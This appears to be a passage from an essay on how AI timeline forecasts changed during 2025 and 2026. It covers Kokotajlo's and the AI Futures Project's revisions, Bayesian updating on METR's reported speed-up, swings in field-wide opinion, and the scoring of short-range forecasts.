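The April 2026 revision is a good example because it breaks the change into parts. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, which a reader can compare with METR's data. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady four-month trend,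 that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, but it rests on his judgement of one model, and he might have chosen a different figure in a different mood.

In August, the AI Futures Project reported that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. It is a modest reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three forecasts. The AI Futures Project also announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. It had been vague about this before, so any difference between its older and newer dates may be partly due to the new assumption.

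The largest jump came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest in the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast moved mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

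Conservation of expected evidence requires a forecaster to change her forecast a lot after a big surprise. It is harder to judge how far to trust the surprise, given METR's wide range for the total speed-up. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that she gives a real speed-up of this size a 4% chance. She thinks METR would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The report then raises her probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to 20%. If a real speed-up implies an 80% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and otherwise the chance is 25%, her forecast should be 36%. To get above 50%, she would have to think that, if the speed-up weren't real, the chance of METR reporting it was below 3%.

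Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, including Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated and several simple extrapolations that pointed to 2027 or 2028. They also considered ways their model might have been wrong, and such errors would justify giving the speed-up more than a 4% chance to begin with. But one of their methods keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate, so it leaves out the chance that the estimate is wrong.

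### The swing of 2025 and 2026

Opinion across the field swung too. After the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, many people expected AGI within a few years. By October 2025 they had become gloomy, and by February 2026 they were excited again. According to a January 2026 article by 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the course of 2025. The date slipped by 28 months in one year, and a constant hazard can explain at most 12 of those months.

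Bad news accounted for the rest. Many people had hoped that training models on mathematics and programming would also make them good at booking flights or organising events, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also estimated that over two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains came from letting them think for longer, which costs money every time. By July 2026 Wiblin had partly withdrawn this second point. A later analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that an AI's cost for a task stayed at around 3% of a person's even as the tasks got longer. So the pessimism rested partly on evidence that was reasonable at the time but later looked weaker.

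A measurement that covers the whole period helps separate evidence from mood. Wiblin uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks. The index began to rise two to three times as fast in September 2024 and kept that pace through the periods of gloom and excitement. GPT-5 was on the trend, though the public considered it a flop. Someone who forecast from the index alone would barely have changed their dates, while the people around them changed their minds twice.

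The index can miss things, though. In its February update, 80,000 Hours suggested that models had crossed a threshold of usefulness, which can make steady progress feel sudden. It also judged that opinion had probably overshot in both directions. This would fit a pattern that *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. People reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Opinion in a field that gets a little weak evidence every week would then swing often, but respond slowly when something important happened.

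In July, Wiblin showed how to resist this. He listed what had happened in 2026 and asked whether each item had surprised him. The continued growth of METR's time horizons impressed him, but he had expected it, so he didn't change his forecast. Five developments made AGI seem closer, including useful agents arriving about a year early, soaring revenue and Anthropic's reports of faster research. AI's poor performance at messy real-world tasks made it seem further off. Overall, his timeline shortened by about a year, much less than the change in mood would suggest.

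Even this list may include some news twice. Useful coding agents are a large part of why revenue grew so quickly and why Anthropic's research sped up. Someone who had fully updated on the agents in December should have expected much of the revenue growth and the faster research.

The same year's news can also make an event less likely by one date and more likely by a later one. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because he had seen no unusually fast progress. He saw a reasonable case that the same observations made automation by 2033 more likely, since they strengthened the steady trend, though not by enough to outweigh the bad news. Asking only whether his timelines got longer or shorter would miss this difference.

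### Short-range forecasts that have resolved

Forecasts about the next year or two can be scored while the main event is still uncertain. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. In August, AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures to include and how to average them.

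The scenario was faster than its authors expected, so real progress falling behind it doesn't show that their forecast was too fast. 80,000 Hours notes that they thought a superhuman coder would arrive about a year and a half later than in the scenario. The scenario has full coding automation in early 2027, roughly two years after publication, so taking another year and a half would mean moving at a little under 60% of its pace. Real progress was slightly faster than that.

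Other forecasters mostly expected slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress.

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions | Too slow, by the most |
| General public | Also far too slow |
| AI experts | Too slow, but by less |
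| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast |
| Todd himself | Too slow |

Forecasts for 2025 alone did better. 80,000 Hours describes a set made at the start of that year, mostly by people who expected AGI fairly soon. On average, they were about right on benchmarks, but they predicted annual revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies when the actual figure was $30 billion.

A group that repeatedly errs in the same direction can predict its error and should correct for it. It's less clear that these results call for a large correction, because they are closer to a single test than to dozens. All of Todd's forecasts cover the same 18 months, so one surprise, such as the success of coding agents, could have made most of them wrong at once.

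A forecaster's good record on short-range forecasts supports their long-range date only if the two are connected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Benchmark scores can therefore help decide between those two groups. But someone can expect human-level AI late and still predict high scores, because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work. No benchmark result would count against that person's late date, so they should name some other observation that would.

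### Questions to put to a forecaster

A good first question for a forecaster is what last changed her mind. The best answers include an observation, its date and the size of the change, as the April 2026 revision did. If she answers that everyone seems more worried lately, a useful follow-up is what those people saw. A forecaster may be right not to have changed her dates for years, but she should be able to say what she expected to see in that time and whether she saw it.

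An old forecast is comparable with a new one only if both give a median date for the same event under the same assumptions. It is even better to record, each time, the forecaster's probability that the event happens by a fixed year.

It also helps to ask the forecaster what would change her mind next, and by how much. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and says she would go up to 48% if a model matched an unseen human training method on three different problems within a year. She gives that result a 25% chance. Conservation of expected evidence then requires her to go down to 24% if the year passes without it, because 0.25 × 48 + 0.75 × 24 = 30. If she says she wouldn't lower her forecast at all in that case, then either the success wouldn't really raise it or she doesn't believe 30%.
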